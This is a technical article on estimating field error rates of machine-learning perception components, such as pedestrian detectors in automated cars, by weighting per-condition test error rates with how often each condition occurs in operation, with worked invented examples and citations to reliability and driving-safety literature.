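# Estimating field error rates of machine-learning components from test data and the frequency of operating conditions

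## Why the error rate on a test set differs from the error rate in use

A machine-learning component is software that engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule. For example, the pedestrian detector in a car with automated driving functions takes in camera images and returns the positions of people. Before release, the developers run the component on a test set, a collection of examples that people have already labeled with the right answers, and count its errors. The people responsible for safety need to know how often the component will err on public roads. The error rates on the test set and on the road can differ by a factor of two or more, even if all errors are counted correctly.

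Most of the work on this difference concerns perception for automated driving, where labelled data is expensive and a missed object can kill somebody. The methods are older and more general, and come from software reliability engineering and sampling statistics.

Test-set error is the share of test examples on which the component errs. Every example counts equally, whether it shows a pedestrian at noon or in sleet at midnight. The field error rate is the number of errors the component makes in actual use (which engineers call "the field") per stated unit of exposure, such as a video frame, a kilometre or an encounter with a pedestrian.

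*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) defines the true failure probability of a neural network classifier as the chance that it errs on an input drawn at random from its operational dataset, the arbitrarily large pool of inputs that it may receive in operation. Labelling every input in the pool by hand and counting the errors would cost too much, so testers label a sample. If each input has the same chance of selection, the test-set error rate is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. Many development teams cannot sample this way because they have to test before the product is in use, on data collected for another purpose.

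### An invented pedestrian detector

In an invented example, a team tests a pedestrian detector on 10,000 encounters, and the detector misses 35. Each encounter is the car passing one pedestrian. The team then sorts the encounters into four cells, each a different combination of light and weather, so that every encounter belongs to exactly one cell. Recordings from the roads where the car will drive give the share of field encounters in each cell.

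| Cell | Test encounters | Missed | Error rate in the cell | Share of test set | Share of field encounters | Field share × error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 8,000 | 16 | 0.2% | 80% | 62% | 0.124% |
| Day, rain | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% | 10% | 8% | 0.048% |
| Night, dry | 900 | 9 | 1.0% | 9% | 25% | 0.250% |
| Night, rain | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 1% | 5% | 0.200% |
| All | 10,000 | 35 | | 100% | 100% | 0.622% |

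The test-set error rate is 35 in 10,000, or 0.35%. Weighting the error rate in each condition by that condition's share of field use gives 0.62%. The team should therefore expect about 62 missed pedestrians in 10,000 encounters on the road, instead of 35. The 0.62% is uncertain because the night-rain error rate is based on four misses.

The arithmetic is the law of total probability. In words: the overall probability of an error is the sum, over all cells, of the probability of being in the cell times the probability of an error given that cell. As a formula, with *c* standing for a cell:

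$$P(\text{error}) = \sum_{c} P(c)\, P(\text{error} \mid c)$$

The profile-weighted error is the sum of each cell's condition frequency multiplied by its conditional error rate. The condition frequency is the share of field exposure that falls in the cell. The sum is valid only if the cells don't overlap and together cover all operating conditions. A team that entered "night" and "rain" as two separate rows would count rainy nights twice.

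Replacing the field shares with the test shares in the same formula gives products of 0.16, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.04 percentage points, which add up to the test-set error of 0.35%. The raw test-set error is therefore already a weighted average, with weights set by whatever mix of conditions the data collectors happened to record.

The detector and its four conditional error rates were the same in both calculations, and only the mix of conditions changed. Each cell's contribution to the gap of 0.27 percentage points is its field share minus its test share, multiplied by its error rate. The two daytime cells lower the field figure by about 0.05 points. Dry night adds 0.16 points because its share rises by sixteen percentage points at an error rate of 1%. Night rain also adds 0.16 points, although its share rises by only four percentage points, because the detector misses 4% of pedestrians in that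 condition. Misjudging the share of a rare, difficult condition by a small amount can therefore distort the estimate as much as misjudging the share of a common, easier one by a large amount. If the detector had missed 0.35% of pedestrians in every cell, the change in mix would have had no effect.

### The operational profile and the operational design domain

Engineers call the distribution behind the field shares the operational profile. It gives the probabilities of the inputs or conditions that occur when the component is in use. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described it as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, traces the idea to a 1987 book that he wrote with Iannino and Okumoto. The original motive was to make testing resemble real use closely enough for the measured reliability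 to reflect that use.

For ordinary software the profile is a list. Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, prints one for a telephone service that forwards calls, adapted from a project at AT&T. It has eleven operations. Processing a fax call has a probability of 0.15, so the testers gave that operation 15% of the test cases. Recovering from a hardware failure has a probability of one in a million. A team that divided its test cases equally among the eleven would spend about 9% of them on hardware recovery, and its raw failure rate would be of little use to someone who wants to know how the service behaves on an ordinary day. (Musa does let testers take account of criticality as well as frequency, so a rare operation on which a lot depends can still get extra attention.)

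According to the University of Washington lecture slide *Operational profiles*, the profile is strictly a probability density over the entire input space. For a camera, that space contains every possible image, so nobody can write the density down. The four cells in the table are a coarse substitute. A camera has no ready-made list of operations, so somebody had to decide that light and weather were the conditions worth separating.

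An operational design domain (ODD) specifies which operating conditions may occur but not how often, though people often treat a description of the ODD as a description of those frequencies. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary of driving automation, defines the ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system is designed to function, including environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of certain road features. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) reproduces this definition. An ODD that permits driving at night in the rain is consistent with those conditions making up either 5% or 0.5% of use, and in the invented example that difference alone accounts for nearly a third of the field error rate.

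Two fleets with the same operational design domain (ODD) can have different operational profiles, for example if one works evenings and the other follows school hours. The system's own decisions also affect the profile. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a truck driving ahead of the automated car. The chance of meeting one depends on the ODD, but a route planner that prefers highways also changes it. An operational profile is therefore specific to one system in one deployment, and using a figure from another fleet needs a justification.

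### How test sets come to depart from the field

Much of the difference between test conditions and operating conditions arises because test data is collected when and where it is convenient. Recording crews tend to drive during working hours, near the office and in whatever season the project runs, which can produce a test set with 80% of its data recorded in dry daylight. Public benchmark datasets also reflect the habits of the people who assembled them.

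Sahu and Carlan measured how well RailSem19, a public set of 8,500 images taken from the front of trains and trams, covered their description of the ODD. Of the 714 possible pairs of labels in that description, 712 appeared together somewhere in the data, a coverage of 99.71%. But they had picked the labels by hand, and the weather labels in the test images were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with no fog. When they added synthetic fog to the test images, their track-finding network's score on a standard measure of overlap between predicted and true image areas fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. The coverage figure gave no indication of this weakness. It also doesn't measure how often conditions occur, because a single image is enough for a combination to count as covered, a limitation that Sahu and Carlan acknowledge.

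Cleaning the test data also tends to lower the measured error rate. Before testing, engineers commonly remove frames with motion blur, a dirty lens or a label on which the annotators disagreed. Each removal is defensible, but the removed frames are likely to be harder than average, and the car will encounter similar ones on the road. The weighted sum cannot correct for this. If the team discards blurred images from its night-rain data, it can still correct the share of night rain afterwards, but the 4% error rate measured for night rain will be too low.

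Deliberately adding hard cases to a test set makes its error rate too high instead of too low. If the team with the invented detector had collected 2,500 encounters in each cell, which is a sensible plan for learning about rain at night, the same detector would have missed 145 pedestrians in 10,000. The test-set error would then be 1.45%, more than twice the field rate.

Sahu and Carlan recommend enrichment. Following defect-based software testing, in which a good test case is one that could reveal a defect, they define a good test dataset as one that exercises the component with problematic inputs. Measured performance should then fall at first, which they treat as a sign that the new data is effective. In their other case study, of a component that recognises stop signs, the false-negative rate (the share of stop signs missed) was 3.33% on the initial test set, 32.6% on images with synthetic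 snow, and 98.33% on images synthesised to produce patterns of neuron activity that the original data lacked.

None of these figures is a field error rate, and Sahu and Carlan do not present them as such. The snow figure is a conditional error rate, and only if synthetic snow affects the component as real snow does, a question they leave to further research. Its effect on the error rate in use depends on how often it snows. If snow made up 2% of encounters with stop signs and the component missed 3.33% of the rest, the profile-weighted error would be about 3.9%. The effect of the 98.33% figure is even harder to estimate, because nobody knows how often a camera would deliver such images. Sahu and Carlan recognize this problem and want engineers to filter the combinations that a coverage tool proposes, such as sun with snow and a rainbow, by their probability in real life.

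In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) describe the same conflict in software testing. System testing is used both to establish whether the finished software meets its requirements closely enough to move on and to find failures and remove their causes. If testers draw cases at random according to the operational profile, the number of failures per hour of execution at the end of testing should match the number in the field. But to save time, testers avoid repeating similar cases, which Musa and Ackerman call testing compression, so failures occur more often in the test than in use. In their worked example the compression factor is two, so they halve the measured failure rate to predict the rate in the field.

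A single correction factor for the whole test is crude. It needs a reliable source and becomes wrong as soon as the test mix or the field mix changes. The per-cell sum needs more information, but the team can adapt it to such changes by keeping its conditional error rates and replacing the shares. Enrichment is also harmless if the testers know how much they favoured each input. Several of the methods that Guerriero and colleagues compare deliberately select likely failures, then divide each result by its selection probability. This is closely related to the importance weights that correct a test set example by example. Enrichment becomes a problem when a team keeps no record of how it enriched the data and reports the raw percentage.

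### Two meanings of "occurrence"

The word "occurrence", which safety engineers soon encounter when they want to use an error rate, has different meanings in ISO 21448 and in failure mode and effects analysis.

ISO 21448, the international standard for the safety of the intended functionality of road vehicles, covers hazards that arise from gaps in the specification or limits of the technology rather than from broken parts. A triggering condition, such as low sun that blinds a camera, is a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The standard describes occurrence as the "probability of encountering triggering conditions during the operating phase of the functionality". Putze and colleagues, who examined the standard's vocabulary term by term, found this wording in a note but no formal definition, and they propose making the note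 the definition. Occurrence in this sense is a condition frequency. It describes the vehicle's surroundings and does not measure how well the component copes with them.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a part can fail, with causes and consequences, and scores each entry. The occurrence rating measures how often the team expects a failure cause to arise. In the scheme of two industry bodies, the American AIAG and the German VDA, it runs from 1 (extremely low) to 10 (extremely high) and is described as "Prediction of Failure Cause Occurring" (AIAG and VDA, 2019). According to Accendo Reliability's *The Scale from Remote to Certain*, some teams apply the rating to the failure mode or its effect instead of the cause.

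A wrong test mix distorts this rating, among other things. *Deriving Failure Rates in a Hierarchy of FMEAs* describes test results as the typical source of an occurrence rating, and for a new part they may be the only source. *A Tool for Ensuring Consistent Occurrence Ranking in FMEAs* (2008) observes that new systems have no field data from which to estimate the probability of occurrence, and that teams who go by "feel" instead produce inconsistent rankings. A newly trained machine-learning component also has no field data, so if a team rates it on the raw test-set error, the rating will depend on which conditions the data collectors tended to sample.

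The two meanings of "occurrence" give different numbers for the invented detector. Suppose that analysts name night rain as a triggering condition. Its occurrence under ISO 21448 is 5%, the share of field encounters that happen in night rain. In an FMEA of the whole car, "detector misses a pedestrian in night rain" could be listed as a cause of late braking. The frequency behind its occurrence rating would be that 5% times the detector's 4% miss rate in night rain, or 0.2% of encounters. An analyst who copied the 5% from the ISO 21448 analysis into the FMEA would overstate the cause's frequency by a factor of 25.

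## Defining the error, the unit of exposure and the conditions

The 0.62% miss rate for the invented pedestrian detector depends on three decisions the team made before counting: what counts as a miss, which unit of exposure to divide the misses by, and which conditions define the cells. Other reasonable decisions would change the rate calculated from the same recordings, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

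### Which errors count

A detector returns an answer for every camera frame. At ten frames per second, a pedestrian who is visible for four seconds appears in 40 frames. The detector can miss the pedestrian in some of these frames without affecting the car, because a tracker (software that follows objects from frame to frame) bridges short gaps.

Suppose each of the 10,000 test encounters lasted 40 frames, and the detector missed the pedestrian in 20,000 of the 400,000 frames. The team counted an encounter as missed only if the detector missed the pedestrian in enough consecutive frames to delay braking, which gave the 35 misses. Suppose also that the pedestrian crossed the car's path in 500 of the encounters, and that these included three of the 35 misses.

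| What counts as an error | Errors | Counted over | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A miss in one frame | 20,000 | 400,000 frames | 5% |
| A miss long enough to delay braking | 35 | 10,000 encounters | 0.35% |
| A miss that long, with the pedestrian in the car's path | 3 | 500 encounters with a crossing pedestrian | 0.6% |

All three rates are correct. The 5% rate is the easiest to measure and the least informative about accidents. The 0.6% rate is the closest to actual harm, but it is based on three events.

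In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) formally connect errors in individual frames to harm. They call any frame in which the component's output differs from the truth a misperception. A frame misperception pattern selects misperceptions of one type, such as a missed object within 20 metres of the car. A misperception pattern describes a stretch of driving, such as one in which at least 30% of the frames contain such a miss. A hazardous misperception pattern combines a sequence of errors with a driving situation in which that sequence leads to a crash. Losing sight of an oncoming car for a second is hazardous if the automated car is waiting to turn left across its path, but may be harmless otherwise.

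Salay and colleagues use the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, with a detector that uses lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) at ten frames per second. From a physical model and simulation, they calculated that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so the detector has to miss the stopped vehicle in at least 14 frames before a crash is possible. They count any approach with 14 or more misses as hazardous, even if the misses are scattered, which is deliberately pessimistic because the tracker would bridge many scattered misses.

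The effect on the error rate is large. In uncrowded scenes the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of frames, a figure Salay and colleagues raised to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If each frame independently has a 6.7% chance of a miss, the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames is about 1 in 87,000.

That figure depends heavily on independence between frames, as Salay and colleagues acknowledge. They expect that a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once will probably go on missing it. If one stopped vehicle in a thousand had a shape that the detector missed in every frame, the probability of the hazardous pattern would be at least 0.1%, nearly ninety times the calculated figure, while the frame error rate would hardly change. A team with enough recordings should therefore count long misses directly rather than derive their frequency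 from the frame error rate.

In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) developed the idea further and fitted it to ISO 21448. STEAM is a causal model that adds timing to the standard's chain from triggering condition to harm, so that engineers can specify how many errors, over what period, make up a hazardous error pattern. MoSAFE is the method for finding these patterns. Engineers start from the collision and work backwards through the planner and the tracker to the detector, identifying at each stage which inputs could have produced the dangerous output.

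In one example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second brakes gently for a stopped vehicle over 15 seconds, or 150 time steps. The car can hit the vehicle only if it fails to brake for a total of at least 1.97 seconds. The planner stops braking if the tracker reports no obstacle, and the tracker can correct the detector's misses but never adds any. The detector must therefore miss the vehicle in at least 19 of the 150 frames for a collision to be possible, and in about 36 for a crash in the most severe injury class.

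The outcome depends on the timing of misses as well as their number. In one calculation, two interruptions of braking totalling 4 seconds led to an impact at 6 metres per second, as did a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment. A threshold of 19 misses therefore includes many harmless sequences along with every dangerous one.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method on real driving software in a simulator. Once fitted to that vehicle, the model predicted that 16 consecutive missed frames would be safe. In the simulator, 23 missed frames caused no collisions in 100 runs, 24 caused a collision in 17% of runs, and 27 caused one in every run. The prediction was conservative mainly because the model assumed that the car would accelerate at its maximum rate while the obstacle was undetected.

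The thresholds in these examples (14 frames in 55, 19 in 150, 24 in 56) differ because the speeds, brakes and trackers differ. An error rate defined in this way applies to a detector in a particular vehicle. If the team with the invented detector changes the tracker, it has to recount the misses, but it can reuse the same recordings.

Any threshold also discards information. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away from the road. In one example, they record the distance at which each sensor locates an obstacle accurately enough, rather than a pass or a fail. A pass mark would count a slightly late detection as a total failure, even if the car could still have stopped or hit the obstacle at a much lower speed. However,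 they need a simulation to work out from the distances whether the car would collide. The weighted sum needs a yes-or-no error, but a team that also stores the distances or the missed frames can change the threshold later without relabelling the data.

### The unit of exposure

The error rates and the condition frequencies have to refer to the same unit of exposure. This is easy to get wrong because the two usually come from different sources. Testers count misses per encounter, while fleet records usually give driving time.

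Suppose that the team with the invented detector has no recordings of field encounters and uses the fleet's driving hours instead.

| Cell | Error rate per encounter | Share of driving time | Time share × error rate | Share of encounters | Encounter share × error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.2% | 72% | 0.144% | 62% | 0.124% |
| Day, rain | 0.6% | 8% | 0.048% | 8% | 0.048% |
| Night, dry | 1.0% | 17% | 0.170% | 25% | 0.250% |
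| Night, rain | 4.0% | 3% | 0.120% | 5% | 0.200% |
| All | | 100% | 0.482% | 100% | 0.622% |

Weighting by driving time gives 0.48%, more than a fifth below the correct 0.62%. The cars meet pedestrians more often per hour at night, perhaps because their evening trips go past stations and restaurants. Night rain accounts for 3% of the hours but 5% of the encounters. The 0.48% comes from multiplying shares of hours by misses per encounter, so it is not an error rate per hour either. It would be meaningful only if the cars met pedestrians equally often per hour in all four cells.

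The team can repair the figure if it knows how many encounters occur per hour in each cell. With *t* for a cell's share of driving time and *r* for its encounters per hour, the cell's share of encounters *q* is

$$q_c = \frac{t_c\, r_c}{\sum_k t_k\, r_k}$$

Only the ratios between the encounter rates matter here, but their absolute values are also needed to convert the final estimate into a rate per hour, which a safety target may require.

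Behind the choice of unit is a distinction between failures per demand and failures per hour. Werling and colleagues speak of discrete and continuous mode. In discrete mode a short event demands a reaction, such as another vehicle cutting in. The rate of hazardous behaviour is then the number of such events per hour multiplied by the probability of failure per event. In continuous mode the system handles a situation over a period of time, such as following a truck, and can fail at any moment. The rate is then the share of driving time spent in that situation multiplied by the failures per hour within it:

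$$\lambda_{\text{discrete}} = \lambda_{\text{scenario}} \times p_{\text{failure}} \qquad\qquad \lambda_{\text{continuous}} = p_{\text{scenario}} \times \lambda_{\text{failure}}$$

Here λ is a rate per hour and *p* is a probability or a share of time, so both products are in failures per hour. The 0.48% figure is wrong because it combines a share of time from continuous mode with a failure probability from discrete mode. Werling and colleagues match the two modes to distinctions in older standards. ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics, distinguishes exposure by frequency from exposure by duration. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, distinguishes low-demand from continuous mode.

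A missed pedestrian is a failure per demand, because it can happen only when a pedestrian is present. A false alarm, in which the detector reports a pedestrian on an empty road, does not occur during an encounter, so the team has to count false alarms per hour or per kilometre and weight the rate in each condition by that condition's share of hours or kilometres. One detector may therefore need two operational profiles, one based on encounters with pedestrians and the other on hours or kilometres.

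Frames are a poor unit of exposure when encounters differ in length. A pedestrian standing beside a car in a traffic jam may be in view for 600 frames, while one who steps out between parked vans may be in view for only ten. A rate per frame therefore gives the harmless encounter sixty times the weight of the dangerous one. Analysts can still use frames if they make the conversion explicit. Salay and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that the car meets a stopped vehicle at every intersection, that intersections are 500 metres apart, and that the car moves 1.11 metres per frame. About one frame in 450 is then the end of an approach to a stopped vehicle, which expresses the frequency of this situation in the same unit as the rest of their calculation.

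### Where the conditions come from

Most teams start from a published taxonomy, a hierarchical vocabulary for describing an ODD, such as the British specification BSI PAS 1883 or the later international standard ISO 34503. Both sort the ODD's attributes into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and lighting) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). A shared vocabulary makes it less likely that the team labelling the test data and the team analysing the fleet's driving mean different things by "rain".

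The taxonomies are written for whole vehicles, so the list contains attributes that make no difference to a camera and may omit some that do. Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort conditions by whether they affect what the sensors receive and, separately, whether they affect how an error leads to harm. An obstacle's colour affects only the image, road friction affects only the braking, and the obstacle's presence affects both. To estimate the detector's error rate, the team needs the conditions that affect the image. Friction belongs in the calculation of what happens after a miss. Rain belongs in both calculations because it shortens detection distances and lengthens braking distances. Werling and colleagues warn that treating these two effects as independent could underestimate the risk.

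Safety engineers also search for triggering conditions that no taxonomy lists. Zhu (2025), in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a doctoral thesis written in collaboration with Volkswagen, divides conditions into the presence or absence of something, the way something behaves, and interactions between several things. Fog, a pedestrian who turns back halfway across the road, and low sun on a wet surface would be examples. The scheme goes back to *Systematization and Identification of Triggering Conditions*, a 2022 conference paper by Zhu, Philipp, Hungar and Howar. The kind of condition affects how it can be counted. Fog can be tagged on a single frame, but turning back takes time, so the tag has to cover the whole encounter. A table that lists sun and road surface separately does not show how often low sun and a wet surface occur together.

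Zhu uses both experts and data to find such conditions. In workshops, experts model a driving scenario, work out which manoeuvres would be hazardous in it, and look for environmental conditions that could cause them. A separate program reconstructs scenes from test drives in which the automated system disengaged.

A statistical search can find scenes worth the experts' time. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, tested one on a lidar detector, using recordings made mostly on European highways. They began with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities given its causes. Experts drew the arrows, for example from occlusion to missed detections, and the researchers estimated the probabilities from 80% of the data.

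They then looked for scenes in the remaining 20% that fit the network poorly. For each object, they calculated how probable its outcome was under the network, and what share of the training objects had outcomes at least as improbable. They flagged a scene if more than 5% of its objects fell among the rarest 5%. On average, this left 3.68% of the test scenes for the experts to examine.

In the test for missed detections, the experts found a possible new condition in 33 flagged scenes and none in 29. Traffic density and vehicle dimensions came up most often, 20 times each. Adee and colleagues then added candidate conditions to the network and repeated the test. Adding traffic density reduced the number of flagged scenes by about 25%, and the experts accepted it as a triggering condition. Adding vehicle activity (whether a vehicle was parked, stopped or moving) raised the number by 29%, and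 the experts rejected that condition. Adding the distinction between highway and urban driving lowered the number by only 4%, which the experts called inconclusive because the data contained 199,645 highway points and 863 urban ones.

The method saves a great deal of expert time, but a condition that makes the network fit better does not necessarily raise the error rate, so the error rate under that condition still needs measuring. Adee and colleagues also point out that traffic density might stand in for an unrecorded third factor, and that they cannot show the resulting list is complete. The search had almost no power in the urban setting, which would matter most to anyone deploying in a city. Unlisted conditions need separate treatment, because no choice of cells can correct for them.

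Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that teams need to identify triggering conditions. A detector may miss an object because of image noise or something in the background that nobody can describe, and proving the cause would require a second image that differs only in that respect. They think it is enough to divide the operating conditions into parts and measure the error rate in each. Known triggering conditions can still help teams decide where to draw the boundaries between parts.

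They are right about estimating a field error rate, since the weighted sum doesn't use causes. Causes matter more to an engineer who wants to repair the detector. But the sum does require the test examples in each cell to resemble the field examples in that cell, at least in whatever affects the error rate. Suppose that "night, dry" contains lit streets, where the invented detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians, and unlit roads, where it misses 3%. If 80% of the dry-night test encounters took place on lit streets, the cell's error rate is the 1% used earlier. If only half of the field encounters do, the true rate is 1.75%, and the overall figure rises from 0.62% to 0.81%. Lit streets and unlit roads should then be separate cells, whether or not anybody can explain why the detector misses more pedestrians in the dark.

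### Turning conditions into cells

A single encounter can happen at night, in rain and with a parked car partly blocking the view. The team gives each combination of conditions its own cell so that no encounter falls into two. For night and rain, the cells are night only, rain only, both, and neither.

The "neither" cell makes the set exhaustive. Salay and colleagues define a nominal condition as the absence of every other listed condition, so each approach to a stopped vehicle falls into exactly one class. In their example, the only special condition is a crowded scene. They admit that the nominal class may contain difficult cases that nobody has named, and suggest splitting it further. A low error rate in the nominal cell therefore does not show that every situation in it is easy.

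Each boundary also needs a number. Salay and colleagues define a crowded scene as one with more than ten objects within 40 metres. The team with the invented detector has to decide whether drizzle counts as rain and when dusk becomes night, then apply the same rules to the test data and the field data. If annotators tag rain when they see drops in the image, but the field figures come from a rain gauge with a higher threshold, the test and field columns of the table describe different conditions under the same name. The team also has to decide how to handle encounters without a tag, because dropping them would bias the result if annotators leave the tag blank mainly on dark or blurred images.

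### When there are too many cells

Splitting every overlap multiplies the number of cells. Two conditions with two levels each give four cells, while ten with three levels each give 3^10, or 59,049. The 10,000 test encounters would leave at least 49,049 of these empty, and most of the others would contain too few encounters to show a miss. Many combinations, such as snow in high summer, hardly ever occur, but removing them seldom leaves a manageable number.

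Before building cells, it helps to drop conditions that make no difference. Werling and colleagues do this with designed experiments on a test track, relying on the common observation that a few factors and simple interactions account for most of a system's behaviour. They illustrate the procedure with invented data on how the distance at which a sensor detects another vehicle depends on four factors: that vehicle's sideways offset and orientation, the automated car's speed, and precipitation.

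An experiment that changed one factor at a time, with 100 runs in total, showed an effect of offset and speed only. A second experiment ran all 16 combinations of high and low values six times each, for 96 runs, and also showed an effect of orientation and an interaction between orientation and speed. The second result was right, because the data had been generated from a known equation that includes these effects. In that equation, orientation has no effect at low speed, and the first experiment had varied orientation only at low speed. Similarly, a team that screens rain only in daylight could discard it even if it affects the error rate in the dark. If a sound screening keeps three of the ten conditions, 27 cells remain.

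A team can also merge cells. This does no harm if the merged cells have equal error rates or occur in the same proportions in the test data and the field. In the running example, rain accounts for 11.1% of daytime encounters in the test data and 11.4% in the field, so merging the two daytime cells leaves the overall estimate at 0.62%, even though the detector misses pedestrians three times as often in the rain. At night, rain accounts for 10% of encounters in the test data but 16.7% in the field. Merging the night cells gives an error rate of 1.3% for night encounters, which make up 30% of all field encounters, and lowers the overall estimate to 0.56%. A team that merges cells only because they are small will tend to merge the rare, difficult ones.

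Covering combinations of a few conditions at a time may be enough to check the test data for gaps. In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) propose choosing a small number *k* and requiring the data to cover every combination of levels for any *k* of the conditions. With *k* equal to two, ten conditions with three levels each form 45 pairs with nine combinations per pair, so the data must cover 405 combinations instead of 59,049. Each combination can also have a weight that sets its minimum number of examples. This is stricter than Sahu and Carlan's coverage figure, for which a single image was enough.

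The 405 combinations are useful for deciding what to record next, but pair coverage cannot replace the cells in the weighted sum. Every encounter belongs to 45 pairs, so adding up frequency times error rate over all pairs would count it 45 times. A dataset can also cover every pair and still contain no pedestrian in dark clothing on a rainy night, if dark clothing in rain, dark clothing at night and rain at night appear only in separate encounters.

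A program can also search the tags for weak subsets, combinations in which the component errs unusually often, and the team can give those subsets their own cells and merge the rest. Searching many combinations produces false leads. If the program tested all 405 pairs at the 5% significance level on a detector that was equally good everywhere, about 20 would look weak by chance. Even a real weakness tends to look worse than it is in the data used to find it, because the search selects extreme results. The team should use the search to draw cell boundaries, then measure error rates on fresh examples.

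### Wrong condition tags

Small tagging errors can substantially distort the measured error rate of a rare cell. Suppose that annotators tag 5% of the dry-night test encounters as rain because the streets are still wet. These 45 encounters join only 100 that did take place in rain, so nearly a third of the "night, rain" cell is now dry. The cell's measured error rate falls from 4% to about 3.1%, and the overall estimate falls from 0.62% to 0.58% if the field shares come from an accurate weather record.

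If the annotators make the same mistake on the field data, the two mistakes partly cancel. The cell's error rate is still too low, but its share of field encounters grows from 5% to 6.25%, and the overall estimate comes to 0.60%. Tagging both datasets consistently can therefore matter more than tagging one accurately. The mistakes don't cancel completely because real rain makes up 69% of the contaminated cell in the test data and 80% in the field.

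Tagging errors that coincide with detection errors are harder to notice. A program that infers the weather from the detector's camera may fail on the same dark, blurred images as the detector. If it tags one of the four missed night-rain encounters as dry, the measured error rate in night rain drops from 4% to 3%. A rain gauge, or the sun's position calculated from time and place, doesn't depend on the camera's images.

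Wrong object labels can make a correct detection look like a miss. In the flagged scenes that Adee and colleagues gave to their experts, labelling errors came up eight times as an explanation for unexpected misses, more often than the difference between highway and urban driving. Checking every miss in the rarest cells by hand takes little effort because there are few of them. In the invented test set, a single false miss in night rain would account for a quarter of that cell's error rate.

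## Estimating how often each condition occurs

In the hypothetical pedestrian-detector example, the team took its condition frequencies from recordings of the roads where the car will drive. Many teams have no such recordings before release, so they estimate the frequencies from weather records, data on other people's driving, logs of earlier fleets, published catalogues and expert opinion. Each source covers only some conditions well, and few include counts of encounters with pedestrians.

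### Weather records and traffic counts

Weather services publish how many hours it rained, but the share of hours with rain differs from the share of driving done in rain. Roads are busy in the afternoon and nearly empty at four in the morning, so a wet night adds many hours to the weather record but little to the fleet's driving in rain. Suppose that half of the year's hours are dark, that it rains in 10% of the daylight hours and 15% of the dark ones, and that rain does not change how much the cars drive. The invented fleet's share of driving in each condition then compares with that condition's share of the year's hours as follows.

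| Cell | Share of hours in the year | Share of driving time | Share of encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 45% | 72% | 62% |
| Day, rain | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Night, dry | 42.5% | 17% | 25% |
| Night, rain | 7.5% | 3% | 5% |

A team that used the calendar shares as weights would estimate a field error rate of 0.85%, more than a third above the correct 0.62%, because those shares give the dark hours far too much weight. In practice, weather also changes how much people drive and walk, which shifts the shares again.

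Innamaa, Norros and colleagues (2014), in *Road traffic incident risk assessment*, describe the difference with a concept from the theory of random point processes. The stationary probability of rain is the chance that it is raining at a random moment. The Palm probability is the chance that a randomly chosen driver is driving in rain. One way to estimate it from a traffic counter is to split the record into short intervals and divide the number of vehicles that passed in rain by the number of all vehicles. With *v* for the number of vehicles in interval *i*:

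$$P_{\text{driver}}(\text{rain}) = \frac{\sum_{i\,\text{with rain}} v_i}{\sum_{i} v_i}$$

According to *The Palm distribution of traffic conditions*, the Palm distribution is easy to compute where road, weather and traffic measurements exist. Innamaa and colleagues applied the method to Ring I, a ring road in the Helsinki area, using data from eight traffic counters, road weather measurements and 1,120 accidents from 2008 to 2012. Snowfall, heavy rain and poor visibility were more common just before accidents than among drivers in general. Between 15:00 and 17:00 on weekdays, the accident risk was 50% higher than usual. Comparing accidents with clock time would have exaggerated that figure, because traffic is also heavy during those hours.

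*Distribution of Road Conditions and Road Temperatures in Finland as Kilometres Driven* (Itkonen, Mesimäki and Innamaa, 2022) estimates that drivers in Finland cover 56% of their annual kilometres on dry roads, 29% on wet or moist roads, and 12% on snow, ice or sleet. In the winter months, the share on snow, ice or sleet rises to 38%. The figures for main roads come from sensors in the road surface. For smaller roads and city streets, the researchers adjusted the main-road estimate with the help of road weather experts, so an estimate for a city fleet would rely mostly on the adjusted figures.

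Itkonen and colleagues counted surface conditions because they were studying tyre wear. A road stays wet after the rain stops, so the 29% for wet roads overstates the share of driving in rain, which is the relevant figure for a camera. The share of kilometres driven in a condition can also differ from the share of driving time. In a study that Innamaa and colleagues review, snow slowed free-flowing traffic in Minneapolis–St. Paul by 19%. If Finnish drivers slowed down as much, the wintry 12% of kilometres would take up about 14% of driving time.

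### Recorded drives

Naturalistic driving studies record interactions between road users, such as another car cutting in, that public records of weather and traffic volume don't include. Researchers install cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars and record their normal driving. Because the recordings capture light, weather and traffic together, analysts can count combinations of conditions directly. However, the resulting frequencies may not apply to a delivery van or a robotaxi, which may drive at different hours and on different streets than the volunteers.

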